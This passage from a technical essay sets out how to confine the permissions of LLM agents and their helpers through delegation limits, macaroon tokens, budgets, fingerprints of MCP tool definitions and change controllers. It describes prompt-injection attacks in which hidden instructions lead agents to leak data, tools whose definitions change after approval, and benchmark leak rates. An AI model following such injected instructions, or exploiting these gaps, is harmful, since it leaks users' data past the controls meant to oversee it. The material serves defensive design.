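A designer can limit what any helper may do, even though nobody can list in advance every helper that an agent will start. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that three of the four common frameworks they examined had no built-in way to confine delegated authority, and the fourth had only a partial one. Both work for VotalAI, which has a product for this purpose.

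A natural rule is that an agent may pass on only rights it already has. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to grants that list a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many further levels of delegation are allowed. A child grant must have a purpose within its parent's, a subset of the parent's data kinds, operations and destinations, and fewer further levels. An agent that summarises a confidential contract can therefore delegate to a formatter that may send its output only to the user. If the formatter follows instructions hidden in the contract and tries to send clauses to an outside address, a monitor outside the model blocks it. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

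A team of unknown size can be checked before it runs if agents can give their helpers only permissions they have themselves. Suppose each helper that Refund starts gets some of Refund's permissions and can otherwise communicate only with the agent that started it and with helpers of its own. If every helper on a route through the flow graph is replaced with Refund, each arrow to or from a helper becomes either an arrow that Refund already had or one from Refund to itself. So the helpers can't open a new route between the original components. If every route from Refund to Pay went through Guard, every route from Refund's helpers to Pay does too.

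This argument fails if Refund can delegate to an agent that already exists. Refund holds the payment right, so DelegateGuard's subset rule would let Refund pass it to Reader. *Bounded Agents* prevents this by limiting the recipient to delegated rights that its own role also allows.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, put the rights in a token called a macaroon, which an agent can narrow without contacting a central server. Each restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

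```
s0 = HMAC(secret, "request 123")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "projects only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
```

HMAC is a one-way function, so an agent that receives only s2 can add a restriction but can't recover s1 to remove one. Before a service acts, the central server recomputes the chain and checks that every agent in it has the right to perform the action. If Reader delegated a payment to Refund, the request would fail because Reader has no payment right. But messages in Notes carry no token, so a customer's text could still influence Refund through them.

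Narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than getting a narrower token through an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. This speedup matters little for now because calls to the language model took about 10 of the 10.8 seconds in a full run. CAPMAS relies on the agents' code being trustworthy and treats only the model's reasoning as unreliable. Malicious code could impersonate another agent, so Veski and colleagues suggest having the network record each agent's identity instead.

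Before any agent runs, CAPMAS chooses the initial rights by matching the user's request against descriptions of the available functions. When it could grant at most ten of 1,217 functions, it included every function the task needed 90.9% of the time, but about three quarters of the rights it granted were unnecessary. For functions absent from its training data, the success rate was 83.5%. Because the matching can't be relied on to leave out a dangerous function, a check before deployment has to cover the possibility that the agents could receive any of the user's rights.

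*Bounded Agents* adds budgets, such as a limit on irreversible actions. A child agent inherits the count of what its parent has used, so starting a new agent doesn't reset it. *Bounded Agents* proves that the set of resources an agent can affect within its remaining budget never grows from parent to child. The proof doesn't limit how much several children can use in total. That would require a shared counter that accepts one update at a time, like Guard's running total.

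### What shrinking rights leave open

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacked workflows in which agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. It reduced leaks from 38 to 9. All nine happened in code review, where the agent's legitimate output was a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers prove that no monitor that ignores a message's contents can prevent such leaks. Protection also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Workers also need a network block so that they can't bypass the monitor.

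The tests in *Bounded Agents* inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have been fooled. On AgentDojo, data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of attack. Unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still worked, because the agent had the right to perform that action. Removing a single pair from the list of forbidden combinations raised data theft on that benchmark from zero to 39.9%. Protection also reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 without them.

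### A tool that changes after approval

Suppose the shop connects Refund to a courier's parcel-tracking tool through MCP, and someone reviews and approves the tool. A month later, the courier or an intruder changes it. According to *ETDI* (2025), MCP clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition at each call, so a tool that changes but keeps its name triggers no new request for approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also reports that clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

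The shop can save a fingerprint of the approved definition and refuse the tool if its current definition no longer matches. *ETDI* proposes signed definitions for a similar purpose. Either method could catch a new function or a new instruction in the tool's description to include the customer's address, but not new code behind an unchanged definition, which *MCP-38* lists as a separate form of the attack.

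The shop can prepare for that case by drawing the courier's server as an untrusted component from the start, with arrows in both directions. The original check then covers anything the new code does through those connections. It will probably report that order data can reach the courier, which is true and useful to know before approval. If the description instead relied on a promise that the tool doesn't store queries, a change on the server could make the result wrong without anyone noticing.

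Pay needs different treatment because the refund guarantee depends on its behaviour. The shop should run a fixed, reviewed version of Pay and install updates only after another review.

### A tool that the agent writes itself

An agent with a shell can write a program and run it. The take-grant model represents this as the create rule followed by grants. The new program starts with no rights and receives only those that its creator can pass on. If the program runs inside the agent's sandbox, the argument about helpers also applies to it.

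*SoK* (2025) proves that no verifier can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever produce an action outside its permissions. The sandbox avoids this problem because it only has to block such an action when the agent attempts it.

A program that an agent writes becomes more dangerous when another component runs it. If Reader saves a script in a shared library and Refund runs it, the script has Refund's permissions. If a scheduler runs it under the owner's account, the script has even more permissions. The description should therefore show the library as a store, with an arrow to every component that runs code from it.

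### Check again or forbid the change?

The simplest policy is to forbid changes while the agents run, as in Alhindi's team, whose seL4 capabilities stay fixed. To add a tool, the firm edits the description, repeats the check and restarts the agents. This keeps the evidence valid, but it would poorly suit an agent whose job includes finding and connecting new services.

An agent whose tools or permissions change while it runs needs a change controller, a program that holds each proposed change, repeats the searches on the new description and applies the change only if they pass. Getting the rules right is harder than running the searches, which are quick.

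The controller has to handle changes one at a time. Suppose Reader and Refund have no link. Letting Reader write to a new file is harmless by itself, and so is letting Refund read that file, but together the two changes open a route from Inbox to Refund. If the controller checked both changes against the old description, it would approve both.

The controller also has to keep track of arrows that no longer exist. Suppose Reader loses access to Inbox and later gains a connection to Guard. The current graph might show no route from Inbox to Guard, but Reader's conversation still contains the mail it read earlier. The controller should keep the old arrow in its searches until Reader restarts with an empty conversation, and for longer if the text also went into Notes.

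The controller becomes part of the trusted base, so agents should not be able to change its rules or approve their own requests. It can repeat searches automatically, but a person has to review new code. For the refund desk, the controller could let Refund start helpers freely and connect a new service once the searches pass. The shop should stop the agents and check the code before installing a new version of Guard, Pay or the controller.
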